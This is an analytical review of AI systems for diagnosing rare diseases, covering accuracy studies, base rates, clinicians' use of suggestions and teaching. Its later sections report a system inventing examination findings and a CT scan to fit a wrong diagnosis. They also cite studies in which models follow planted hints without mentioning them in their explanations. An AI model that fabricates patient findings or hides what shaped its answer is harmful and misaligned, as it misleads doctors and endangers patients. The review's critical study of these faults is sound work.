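The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, takes patients who still have no diagnosis after extensive evaluation. Buckley and colleagues obtained 84 letters that clinicians had written when they referred patients to the Network. Genetic counsellors removed 12 letters because they were too short or there was no diagnosis to check an answer against. CaBot, running on GPT-5.4, then wrote a differential diagnosis for each of the other 72, and a counsellor compared it with the Network's conclusion.

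| Letters | Number | Correct broad category | Specific disease or gene named | Correct top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72 | 50 (69%) | 46 (64%) | 35 (49%) |
| Network confirmed the diagnosis | 26 | 16 (62%) | 13 (50%) | 14 (54%) |
| Network suggested a diagnosis from records | 46 | 34 (74%) | 33 (72%) | 21 (46%) |
| Letter did not mention the diagnosis | 26 | 10 (38%) | 8 (31%) | 6 (23%) |

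According to the abstract, CaBot identified the "working diagnosis" in 50 of the 72 cases, but in the results, 50 is the number of cases in which it got the broad category right. Knowing the category can help get a patient to the right clinic, but the family still won't know which gene to test or which treatment to try. The top-choice column also slightly overstates CaBot's performance. It counts 14 confirmed cases in which CaBot's first choice was in the right category, but that choice was the specific disease or gene in only 12.

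For 46 of the patients, the Network had not confirmed a diagnosis, so CaBot got credit for agreeing with the leading hypothesis that the Network's staff had proposed after reading the records. That agreement is encouraging, but CaBot and the staff could both be wrong in the same way. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 72% of these cases and in 50% of the confirmed ones, so including the unconfirmed cases raises its overall score.

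The last row matters most because a referring doctor often lists the diseases that colleagues have considered, and sometimes the correct one is among them. CaBot can then succeed by picking a name from the letter, which is useful but much easier than thinking of the disease unprompted. In 26 cases the letter did not mention the diagnosis (the confirmed group is the same size only by coincidence), and CaBot named the specific disease or gene in eight. If the letter did mention the diagnosis in all 46 other cases, CaBot must have named it in 38 of them, or 83%.

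Eight out of 26 is 31%, but with so few cases the true rate could be quite different. The Clopper-Pearson method, which Buckley and colleagues use for other results in the paper, gives a 95% interval of 14% to 52%, so CaBot might find the disease in anywhere from about one in seven such patients to about half.

A larger study suggests that about a third is realistic. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a system called liteOdyssey on 515 patients whose diagnoses the Network had eventually established. liteOdyssey listed the correct disease first for 20.4% of them and in the top five for 31.8%. CaBot's comparable figures, from the letters that did not mention the diagnosis, are 23% and 31%. The two studies used different patients and scoring, so the close match is partly luck, but it makes the last row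 of the table easier to believe than the first.

liteOdyssey ranked the correct disease first in 59.3% of 1,243 published cases, but in only 20.4% of cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. The drop is a good measure of how much easier curated cases are than the Network's records. Shyr, Cassini and colleagues note in *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (2025) that these records may be incomplete.

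Still, 20% is a good result for these patients. Standard care had failed all of them, and a correct first suggestion for one in five could end a search that has lasted years. The drawback is the time and testing spent on wrong first suggestions for the other four.

### Systems built for rare diseases

DeepRare, built by a group in Shanghai, is the best-known specialist system. It accepts free text, genetic data or terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for signs and symptoms. A central language model sends the input to more than 40 tools that search the literature, look up similar patients and run older diagnostic software. The model drafts a list of diseases, then searches again for evidence for or against each one. It returns a ranked list with an explanation and references.

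Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* that DeepRare put the correct disease first 57% of the time on average, compared with 33% for the best language model working alone. DeepRare scored 70% or more on some collections of published cases but 29% on records from a Boston hospital. The average seems to give each collection equal weight, although one has 40 cases and the Boston collection has 1,875. Weighting the seven public collections by number of cases gives about 46%.

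Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five physicians who had each practised in rare diseases for at least ten years. On 163 outpatient cases from a Shanghai hospital, DeepRare named the correct disease first in 64.4% and the physicians in 54.6%. The physicians could use search engines but not AI tools. This is a strong result because they were specialists, unlike the generalists in the Microsoft study. However, they worked from the same list of standard terms as DeepRare and never saw the patients, which suits a computer better than a doctor. The team had also dropped 37 of the original 200 cases because the physicians thought those cases contained too little information.

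Exomiser, an older program that diagnostic laboratories already use widely, matches a patient's features against a database of genetic diseases. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) compared it with seven language models on 5,213 published cases of genetic disease. Exomiser listed the correct disease first in 35.5% of cases, and the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did so in 23.6%. Several of Exomiser's developers co-wrote the paper, and the version of o1-preview tested dates from September 2024. But the finding fits the other results, because DeepRare and liteOdyssey both do much better than the language models inside them, and both get part of their advantage from looking up information. DeepRare uses Exomiser as one of its tools.

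### How the systems go wrong

Models may miss diseases that little has been written about. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the admission records of 158 patients at a hospital in Chengdu, who had nine rare blood diseases between them. The hospital had never published the records, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The best model, again o1-preview, included the correct disease in its first ten suggestions for 70.3% of patients.

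All seven models did poorly on the same four diseases: AL amyloidosis, Castleman disease, Erdheim-Chester disease and POEMS syndrome. These have far fewer published papers than most of the diseases the models recognized. But acquired haemophilia also has few published papers, and the models did especially well on it. The records of patients with the four difficult diseases also contained fewer words that pointed to the diagnosis, so vague symptoms may explain as much of the failure as the shortage of papers does.

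Search can make up for much of what a model has not learned. Nguyen and colleagues picked out 150 cases whose diseases they could not link to Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases, and treated these as recently described or poorly indexed. Under exact-match scoring, GPT-5.4 ranked the correct disease first in 6% of these cases on its own and in 31% with access to public medical databases. The full liteOdyssey system, which adds a written diagnostic procedure that clinicians helped revise, reached 61%. CaBot also searches, but its library leaves out most specialist journals, so it might gain less. Any system without search will go out of date, because researchers describe about 260 to 280 new rare genetic diseases a year.

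An AI system can mistake a common illness for a rare disease. Tiredness, aching joints and a positive antinuclear antibody test could fit several rare diseases, but the test is also positive in many healthy people. Zhao and colleagues found that DeepRare sometimes gave too much weight to this result and too little to a more specific one, such as a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase. Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which DeepRare's top five diagnoses did not include the correct disease, and they attributed 41% of the failures to weighing the findings badly.

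All of those patients had a rare disease, however. The rare-disease tests of CaBot, DeepRare and liteOdyssey used patients with known or suspected rare diseases, so they cannot show how often these systems would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a common illness. The risk probably depends on the instructions. DeepRare's task is to list rare diseases, which leaves little room for a common diagnosis such as a viral infection. Yu and colleagues asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, and the models often placed the rare disease below the top of the list, much as a doctor would think of common diseases first.

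In another 38.5% of the DeepRare failures, the system found the right family of diseases but chose the wrong member. For example, it often confused a disorder of the gene *CTCF* with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which looks very similar. Reasoning about symptoms can't separate two diseases that cause the same symptoms, but a genetic test can. When Zhao and colleagues added genetic data for 168 patients, DeepRare's top-1 accuracy rose from 39.9% to 69.1%.

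How much a near miss matters depends on the disease. If two syndromes call for the same gene panel, confusing them may do no harm. Reese and colleagues give a worse example, from an NEJM conference. A pregnant woman had had a heart attack, probably from a tear in a coronary artery, and GPT-4 suggested peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakness of the heart muscle. Both are heart complications of pregnancy, but a doctor would treat them differently.

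A language model can name a real gene and a real disease and wrongly claim that one causes the other. Reese and colleagues note that language models often return erroneous gene identifiers, and they cite a study in which GPT-4 listed the correct gene among its top ten answers in fewer than 14% of 276 published cases. Most of those errors may have been ordinary wrong guesses rather than invented links. But an invented link is a particular problem because few doctors could spot it from memory, and it might lead them to test the wrong gene or falsely reassure relatives.

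Looking genes up in databases also helps. On one collection of published cases, liteOdyssey, which does this, ranked the correct gene first 61.2% of the time, compared with 19.2% for GPT-5.4 alone. CaBot's score on the referral letters doesn't show how often it makes this mistake, because Buckley and colleagues accepted either the disease or the gene as a correct answer. References can be wrong too. Specialists judged 95.4% of DeepRare's references to be reliable and relevant, but some of the others were web addresses that did not exist.

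**Sounding confident when there is no answer.** Some patients have a disease that nobody has described yet, or several ordinary conditions that together look like one strange one. A system should then say that the evidence does not support any diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues excluded letters for which there was no diagnosis to check, and all 515 patients in the liteOdyssey study had received one. These decisions were reasonable, since it is hard to score an answer when nobody knows the truth, but they leave the systems untested on such cases. DeepRare's design is not reassuring, because if none of its candidate diagnoses passes its own check, it collects more evidence and repeats the process until it has a satisfactory answer.

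Asking the same question several times can expose some of this uncertainty. Yu and colleagues ran each case five times and measured how much the lists of diagnoses overlapped. GPT-4o's overlap was 0.15, where 1 means identical lists. For two lists of ten, that would mean fewer than three shared diagnoses. A doctor who asked only once would have no reason to suspect that a second request would produce a mostly different list. The more accurate models in the study tended to be less consistent, so instability was not necessarily a sign of a bad model.

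Checking facts would catch few of DeepRare's errors. The specialists attributed 2.5% of the 200 failures to factual errors and another 2.5% to misuse of retrieved evidence. In the rest, the individual statements could be true while the conclusion was wrong. A diagnosis may therefore be wrong even if a doctor confirms every claim, so the doctor also needs to check which findings DeepRare gave too little weight.

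### What doctors did with the suggestions

Two studies in China tested whether a model's output changed doctors' answers about rare diseases. In the second part of their study, Yu and colleagues gave 28 doctors five blood-disease cases each. The doctors diagnosed each case first from the record alone, again after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1, and a third time after reading the model's reasoning.

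The suggestions helped the doctors who were not blood specialists. Before seeing the list, they did significantly worse than the haematologists, but afterwards the difference was no longer significant. The haematologists, who started from a high level, did not improve significantly. Showing the reasoning added no significant gain for either group, which is disappointing for systems promoted mainly for their explanations. But each doctor saw only five cases, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

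When the list did not contain the correct disease, the doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse. Yu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 46, meaning that the odds of failing to improve were about 46 times as high as when the list did contain it. The 95% interval runs from 6 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is close to unknown. The measure also groups doctors who kept a wrong answer with those who abandoned a correct one. A list without the right disease is unlikely to help, so much of this effect may be a lack of benefit rather than harm. Reading the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

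The doctors rated the bad lists as less useful, but they did so after learning the true diagnosis, so the lower ratings may not mean that they had noticed the problem beforehand.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 42 orthopaedic physicians and 40 short written cases, each describing a different disease. Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed 36 of the 40 correctly. The physicians diagnosed every case alone, then saw Claude's main diagnosis, five alternatives and a brief rationale, and answered again. They also saw a warning that the suggestions might be wrong.

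| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 27 mid-career physicians | 42.2% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy of 15 senior physicians | 58.7% | 83.3% |

Every physician improved. Out of 1,680 pairs of answers, 435 went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong. But the study provides little evidence about whether bad advice does harm, because Claude was wrong in only four cases, and most physicians in both groups had already got those wrong by themselves. Under the study's majority rule, at most 80 of the 1,680 initial answers could have been correct and in conflict with Claude's main diagnosis.

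In one of the four, Claude had listed the correct disease, asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, among its alternatives. After seeing the list, most of the senior physicians diagnosed the case correctly. A good differential can therefore help even when its first choice is wrong, if the reader knows enough to pick the right diagnosis from it.

The physicians also often answered incorrectly when Claude had given them the correct diagnosis. They were wrong both before and after seeing Claude's answer in 437 pairs of answers. Claude's four errors can account for at most 168 of these (four cases for each of 42 physicians), so in at least 269 the physician was wrong although Claude was right. Some of these may be due to scoring, because Li and colleagues counted a label that was too broad as wrong. Even so, rejecting correct suggestions was a much larger problem in this experiment than accepting incorrect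 ones.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The physicians saw the same cases twice on the same day and could not consult reference works, so a second look may have helped, and a textbook might have provided some of the same benefit. The cases were written summaries based on registry descriptions, without the X-rays an orthopaedic surgeon would normally have. The two studies' different results for experienced doctors are easier to explain, because the haematologists were working in their own specialty, whereas many of the orthopaedic cases were genetic or neuromuscular diseases that surgeons seldom diagnose.

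### How common is the disease among these patients?

None of these accuracy figures says how often a suggestion would be right in an ordinary clinic. That depends on the base rate, which is how common the disease is among the patients to whom a tool is applied. Suppose a tool flags patients who may have one particular rare disease. It has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90% of the people who have the disease, and 99% specificity, so it wrongly flags only 1% of those who do not. The chance that a flag is right is:

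(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The table applies this to 10 million people at three base rates.

| Base rate | People with the disease | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 99,999 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 99,950 | about 4% |
| 1 in 50 | 200,000 | 180,000 | 98,000 | about 65% |

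The tool is the same in every row. If 1 in 100,000 people have the disease, a typical rate for a very rare disease in the general population, doctors would have to investigate about 1,100 flagged people to find one patient. If the rate is 1 in 50, as it might be in a specialist clinic that receives patients with the right symptoms, most flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct in the general population, the tool would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 111,000 healthy people.

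A discussant considers thousands of diseases at once, which makes the problem worse. If it checked for each of 7,000 rare diseases separately with 99% specificity, a healthy person would get about 70 false positives. This is one reason such systems rank diseases instead of giving a yes or no for each. But a ranked list always puts some disease first, and if that is a rare disease in a patient with an ordinary illness, it will nearly always be wrong.

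A tool's flags are much more likely to be correct if it looks for any rare disease instead of a specific one. Reese and colleagues estimate that between 3.5% and 8% of people have a rare disease. At those rates, with the same sensitivity and specificity, a flag for any rare disease would be correct 77% to 89% of the time. The real figure would be lower, since many of these people already have a diagnosis, and 99% specificity may be unrealistic for such a vague question. Still, this is a more promising way to search a large population than looking for one disease at a time. *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, which uses language models to search a hospital's entire electronic records for patients with possible rare diseases.

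The safest place for a tool that names specific rare diseases is a genetics clinic or a referral programme like the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, because doctors there have already ruled out most common explanations and can order a test to confirm or reject a suggestion. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepRare is mainly for patients already suspected of having a rare disease, and they leave screening by non-specialists to future work.

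Unfortunately, doctors need the most help elsewhere. In the blood-disease study, the doctors who benefited were the non-specialists, who mostly see patients with common illnesses. A sensible compromise would be to let general practitioners use the tool only once a case has become puzzling, for instance when symptoms have persisted and the usual tests haven't explained them. The base rate of rare disease is higher among these patients than among the practice's patients as a whole, and the doctor could use the tool's answer to decide whether to refer the patient, leaving the diagnosis to a specialist. How much higher would vary between practices, so each would need to measure it before deciding how much weight to give the tool's suggestions.

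## Can learners and doctors rely on the narrated explanation?

A doctor who receives a ranked list of diseases still has to decide how far to trust it. CaBot's narrated talk seems to help, because it goes through the findings that support the diagnosis, the rejected alternatives and the papers behind the argument. Listeners can check that argument against the case. The talk is much weaker as evidence of how the system reached its answer, and at least once it described findings that did not exist.

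### Findings that nobody had reported

A physician and journalist got access to CaBot a few weeks after the Löfgren demonstration. The physician first tried published cases from the JAMA family of journals. CaBot diagnosed most of them correctly, but it mistook one type of tumour for another and a viral mouth ulcer for cancer. ChatGPT misdiagnosed about half of the cases the physician gave it.

The next test used the case of a real patient, a software engineer who became painfully full during dinner after a long bike ride. He woke that night with sharp abdominal pain. Staff at an emergency clinic told him he was probably constipated and gave him laxatives. The pain got worse, he vomited, and a CT scan at a hospital showed a caecal volvulus, in which part of the intestine twists and blocks the digestive tract. Surgeons removed about six feet of his intestines.

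The physician gave CaBot only the outline (the ride, the dinner, the pain, the vomiting and two emergency visits) and did not organize it as a doctor would. CaBot produced a polished presentation full of laboratory values, vital signs and examination findings that were not in the input. It described a swollen upper abdomen, a "succussion splash" (the sound of liquid sloshing in a blocked stomach) and a CT scan that supposedly showed a bloated stomach. CaBot diagnosed gastric volvulus, a twisting of the stomach, but the problem was in a different organ.

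The invented findings fit the wrong diagnosis well, so a listener who asked only whether the evidence supported the conclusion would have found little to object to. Catching the problem required checking the input, which contained no scan. The person who typed in the case can do that easily, but a student or colleague who only watches the video can't. In a hospital, an invented CT report might lead someone to skip the real scan, which revealed the problem in this patient's case.

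The physician then gave CaBot a formal summary of the second emergency visit, written by the doctors who had seen the patient. His haemoglobin had fallen sharply, his white cell count had risen and he was doubled over in pain. This time CaBot used the findings in the summary and did not appear to invent any. It diagnosed an obstruction of the small intestine, possibly from a volvulus (a twist in the bowel) or a hernia, and advised involving surgeons early. The twist was in the large intestine, but the next steps would have been almost the same, and a surgeon would have found it.

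The formal summary contained more information than the outline and was also better organized, so the comparison can't show which of the two made the difference. It also covered only one patient, so it can't be used to estimate how often CaBot invents findings. A plausible cause is CaBot's instructions, which ask for a discussion in the style of two NEJM cases. Such discussions nearly always argue from examination findings and test results, so the model may invent them when the input has none.

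If that is right, better prompts from users would only partly help. The developers could add a step that matches every finding in the talk to a line in the case and deletes any without a match. The system could also ask for missing information before it starts. OpenEvidence, a literature-search tool for doctors, asked clarifying questions when the same physician gave it a recent case.

A system given poor input can also miss a disease without inventing anything. Another doctor, who had nausea and diarrhoea about a week after a picnic, described his illness to ChatGPT. It focused on cyclospora, a parasite found on fresh produce, and a test confirmed it. The physician-journalist later described the same illness to ChatGPT more vaguely, leaving out the character of the stools and the amount of weight lost. This time it suggested gastroenteritis and irritable bowel syndrome and did not mention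 the parasite. The sick doctor had done part of the diagnostic work by choosing which details to include. Students are still learning which details matter, so their case summaries will often be closer to the vague version.

### Does the explanation show how the system reached its answer?

CaBot produces its narration, including every "uh" and "um", by rewriting the finished differential. In the Löfgren talk, the narrator mentioned the cat scratch and added, "I'm not married to it". A human speaker who said this would be reporting that the scratch had seemed worth considering but not very important, whereas in CaBot's script the phrase is a stylistic choice. In the session that The Hospitalist describes, the narrator called a key piece of clinical data "spicy". Manrai told Caruso that the realness of the talks seems to connect with physicians. That realness is useful for keeping a class's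 attention, but it isn't evidence that the diagnosis is right.

A more serious problem is that both the narration and the written differential may not be faithful, meaning that they may not reflect what actually produced the answer. Suppose CaBot chose sarcoidosis because one of its two example cases was sarcoidosis, and then wrote a sound argument based on the lung nodules. Every sentence could be true, yet a reader would have the wrong idea of why the system chose that diagnosis, and reading the text more carefully would not reveal the real reason. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that grading checklists can verify what a model stated but not why. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer and the explanation change with it.

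In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models normally got 86% to 92% right. When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it about as often as the others.

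Such a blunt hint is unrealistic, and developers train these models to follow what users tell them, so the drop in accuracy probably overstates the danger. The missing acknowledgement matters more, because real cases contain hints too. A referral letter may name a suspected disease, or a doctor may type in a working diagnosis and ask for a second opinion. In an experiment by Rodman's team, a chatbot's analysis often stayed close to the doctor's diagnosis even though the chatbot had been instructed to ignore it. If the explanation then cites only the patient's symptoms, the doctor will probably mistake it for independent confirmation.

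The reasoning a model writes before its answer may show more of what influenced that answer than the answer itself does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 answers that misleading hints had influenced. The intermediate reasoning mentioned the hint in 88% of them, but the visible answer did so in only 33%. CaBot's viewers get an essay and a talk based on that essay, both even further removed from the intermediate reasoning. Keeping that reasoning for reviewers would help, although in about 12% of the cases neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint.

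A hint can also have effects that are hard to spot in any text. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several possible effects, including a highly illogical step, which a careful reader could catch, and a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, each of which looks reasonable.

Afolabi and colleagues also had the models quote the words in the question that supported each step of their reasoning. They then blanked out one quotation at a time, and only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that the models didn't use their stated reasoning to reach their answers, because an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a good doctor who lost one of them would usually give the same answer. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing steps one at a time misses the effect of several steps together.

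A better test is whether the written reasoning changes when the question does. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited clinically important details in multiple-choice questions, such as changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever". They changed one question from preventing acute mountain sickness to preventing the chronic form, but the model's reasoning still discussed the acute form and its answer stayed the same. In 72.9% of such tests across 11 models, the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer did not change.

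Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and agreed that none clearly called for a different one. But it is worrying that the reasoning rarely reflected the edit. Two further tests also suggested that the answers depended little on the written reasoning: damaging it barely affected accuracy, and models generally did about as well without writing any. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They stress that decorative reasoning need not be misleading and might still help a reader check the answer.

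These results may not apply fully to CaBot, because most of the models were small and the questions had fixed options. A model can recall which drug prevents mountain sickness without reasoning, but an NEJM conference case is harder. On conferences from the 2000s and 2010s, Buckley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, was right 70% of the time, 17 percentage points below o3. The models differ in other ways too, but intermediate reasoning probably helps on such cases. Even so, a talk the model writes afterwards may leave out the parts of that reasoning that affected the diagnosis.

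A correct diagnosis does not make the explanation more trustworthy. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that on 150 medical exam questions, correct answers often came with less faithful reasoning than wrong ones. One likely reason is that a model can produce an answer it has already learned without relying on the steps it writes down.

Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether an explanation is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites one paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and another arguing that the results depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. These objections make any particular percentage less certain, but they do not give a doctor a reason to assume that a given explanation is faithful.

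For teaching, it may not matter much whether the explanation reflects how CaBot reached its diagnosis. Experts at a conference also present a tidied-up version of their thinking, and students can learn from a sound argument wherever it came from. It matters more in a clinic, because a doctor would not count the answer as a second opinion if they knew it came from a hint in the referral letter. Developers could test CaBot by deleting findings from a case and running it again. If they removed the distribution of the nodules from the Löfgren case and the diagnosis stayed the same, the nodules may have mattered less than they appeared to in the talk. Restrepo reached the same diagnosis without relying on the nodules, so developers would need to repeat the test on many cases.

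### What the blinded comparison measured

The best evidence in favour of CaBot's explanations is a blinded comparison with human experts. For 27 conferences from 2023 onwards, Buckley and colleagues paired CaBot's written differential with the expert's published version in NEJM. Five internal medicine physicians, three of them still in training, read the pairs and tried to identify the AI's text. They were wrong in 46 of 62 trials (74%).

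The physicians probably did notice a difference between the AI and human texts, but took the clearer text to be the human one. Buckley and colleagues conclude that physicians struggle to tell the two apart, but if the texts had been indistinguishable, the physicians would have been right about half the time. They were right in only 26% of trials, with a 95% interval of 17% to 38%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same five physicians made all the judgments. One physician called an expert's text "crazy verbose and really hard to follow" and would have been shocked if a physician had written it.

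In 44 of the trials, physicians also scored both texts from 1 to 5 on overall quality, diagnostic justification, citation quality and learner engagement. CaBot scored higher on all four. This is an advantage for teaching, since students learn little from a discussion they can't follow.

None of the four scores measures whether the diagnosis was correct or whether every finding in the text came from the case. A rater who did not compare the text with the case might have given the twisted-stomach talk a good score for diagnostic justification. The DeepLearning.AI article *More Robust Medical Diagnoses* nevertheless reports that the internists found CaBot's diagnoses "more accurate" than those of human experts.

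The physicians read text, so the comparison also didn't directly test the narrated video. Buckley and colleagues left out cases where the expert had made figures or tables, or had used tools that CaBot did not have. That made the comparison fairer and protected the blinding, but it also removed some of the cases where the expert did something CaBot could not.

### A real reference may not support the claim

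References are the easiest part of a talk to check, and finding them is CaBot's clearest measured advantage. In this test, the system sees a passage from an NEJM discussion with one reference removed and suggests ten papers that might belong there. CaBot found the expert's own source 54% of the time, twice as often as o3 without search.

In the first version of the benchmark, OpenAI's smaller model o4-mini found 25% of the missing papers from memory and 47% with search. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 49% from memory alone. Scores were lower for papers published before 1990 or after 2020, and doctors are least likely to already know the recent ones.

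All of these claims came from experts who had a source for them, so the test can't show what happens when a claim is wrong. CaBot searches for references that are close in meaning to a claim, whether or not they support it, so a mistaken claim can end up with a real reference on the same subject.

A reader has to check that the paper exists, then that it supports the sentence, and then that the sentence applies to the patient. In the twisted-stomach talk, a real paper could have supported the statement that a succussion splash is a sign of gastric volvulus, but nobody had reported a splash in this patient. Search makes invented papers less likely, but it does not reduce invented findings about the patient.

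The physicians in the blinded comparison gave CaBot higher scores for citation quality, but a score from 1 to 5 doesn't show whether they opened the cited papers. A specialist review of a few hundred of CaBot's references, like the one for DeepRare, would be more useful to doctors than the 54% figure.

### Case 28-2025

On 8 October 2025, NEJM published an AI-generated diagnosis for the first time. The patient was a 36-year-old man with abdominal pain, fever and low blood oxygen. Gurpreet Dhaliwal, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco known as an exceptional diagnostician, discussed the case first as the human expert, followed by the AI system, CaBot. According to NEJM Clinician, both had the same case presentation and initial images, and neither had access to the other's reasoning.

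The editors printed CaBot's text verbatim. In a note that Caruso quotes, they warn that the discussion "has not been analyzed for correctness" and that they kept any factual errors so that readers can see the system's strengths and limitations. They leave readers to decide whether AI has a legitimate use in clinical decisions.

Accounts of the result differ. Caruso, writing for Harvard Medical School, reports that CaBot reached a "comparable final diagnosis" to Dhaliwal's. UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2025), a weekly reading list on diagnosis, says Dhaliwal was correct and CaBot was incorrect. Each institution was describing a contest that involved its own system or physician. Both accounts could be fair if CaBot's answer was close but missed something essential, since some standards would count such an answer as correct and others would not.

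Printing the errors was a good decision, because a corrected text would have made CaBot look more reliable than it is. But the note doesn't identify the errors, so readers have to find them themselves. An experienced doctor can find some, but a student might learn a mistake from one of the most respected journals in medicine. Marking the errors would have taught students more. Manrai did not overstate what the case shows. In his December 2025 slides, a reminder that this is "one (or two) cases" comes right after the videos of CaBot and Dhaliwal.

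### Does seeing the reasoning help a reviewer?

CaBot's makers expect a system that shows its reasoning to be more useful to doctors than one that only names a disease. The little evidence available does not support this yet. In the blood-disease study by Yu and colleagues, reading a model's reasoning did not help doctors significantly more than seeing only its list of diagnoses. However, the study was small, and plain written reasoning may be less helpful than a well-made talk.

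Other experiments suggest that the way doctors use a system matters at least as much. In a 2024 study that Rodman co-wrote, doctors with access to ChatGPT diagnosed cases no better than doctors without it, although ChatGPT alone did better than both. In the follow-up, his team told some doctors to read the AI's opinion before analysing the case, and others to form a working diagnosis and then ask the AI for a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors working alone. The team had changed when and how the doctors consulted the AI, so the improvement can't be attributed to better explanations.

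The benefit of an explanation also depends on who reads it. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models, with ChatGPT scoring highest for accuracy, while the laypeople rated all three about equally. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians had judged them more accurate and complete. The study was small, but it gives reason not to treat clarity as a sign of accuracy. Medical students are between the two groups, and a first-year student is probably closer to the laypeople.

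A trial that deliberately gave doctors wrong advice tests more directly whether they notice errors. The most useful experiment on explanations would give some doctors only CaBot's diagnosis, others the written differential and others the full talk. Some of the diagnoses would have to be wrong, to show whether explanations help doctors tell correct diagnoses from incorrect ones or only make them accept both more often.

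### What students might gain and lose

CaBot is attractive as a teacher because it can discuss a new case within minutes at any time of day, and students can question it for as long as they like. It can also show them a different way to reach the answer, as it did when it based its argument on the lung nodules. A teaching hospital could not get an expert like Dhaliwal to do this for every student.

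Students learn most from the differential diagnosis, which seems to be a weaker part of language models' answers. All 21 models in the study by Rao and colleagues gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, but they often failed the strictly scored questions about the differential. A student who sees a correct final diagnosis may wrongly assume that the rest of the discussion is equally good.

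Students could also come to depend on the system. One medical student described consulting AI after almost every patient on a rotation, then realising as he left the hospital that he had not thought about any patient independently that day. He decided to reach his own diagnosis before using AI. Rodman said in The Hospitalist that he worries about loss of skill and now expects learners to make a first attempt without AI.

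The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. In a 2025 study at four Polish centres, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI detection tool, and in about 22% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was not randomized, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods may explain part of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also quite different from building a differential diagnosis. But if a few months with a tool can weaken a skill that doctors have practised for years, students who have not yet acquired the skill may be at greater risk.

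Raja-Elie Abdulnour, a co-author of the CaBot paper, and his colleagues discuss this risk in a 2025 NEJM paper on supervising learners who use AI. They distinguish between losing a skill, never developing it, and learning the tool's mistakes. Learners could pick up CaBot's mistakes in a way that is easy to overlook. A student who trusted the Löfgren talk because its diagnosis was right might also learn from it to order unnecessary biopsies.

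Abdulnour and colleagues want supervisors to ask learners for their own diagnosis and the evidence behind it, and to discuss with them how they used the AI. This would work well with CaBot. Students could write down their differential diagnosis, watch the talk, and then look for claims that the case or the references do not support. The twisted-stomach presentation would make a good exercise if students also got the original outline. These exercises take more of a teacher's time than playing the video, so busy departments may be tempted to skip them.

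Nobody yet knows whether students taught this way would become better diagnosticians. A trial could assign some students to use CaBot after their own first attempt, others to use it freely, and others to conventional teaching, then test them all months later on new cases without AI. The learner engagement scores in the blinded comparison can't replace such a trial because they measure physicians' opinions of the text, not what students learned from it.

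## Do clinicians catch the system's mistakes?

Most plans for using AI in diagnosis assume that an imperfect system is safe if a qualified doctor checks its suggestions before they affect a patient. The American Medical Association promotes the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist a physician's judgment, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). In experiments, doctors have rejected some of the wrong advice they received, but they have also accepted much of it and have often ignored correct advice.

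To review a diagnosis properly, a doctor needs:

- time to go back to the case and not just read the conclusion
- independent information, such as the original record or the patient
- enough knowledge of the field to recognize a wrong answer
- the authority to overrule the system, ideally with no more paperwork than it takes to agree with it.

Doctors can miss a system's mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it in doctors who used older decision-support software. The review also raises the concern that language models make the problem worse because they write so fluently, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

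### A trial with planted errors

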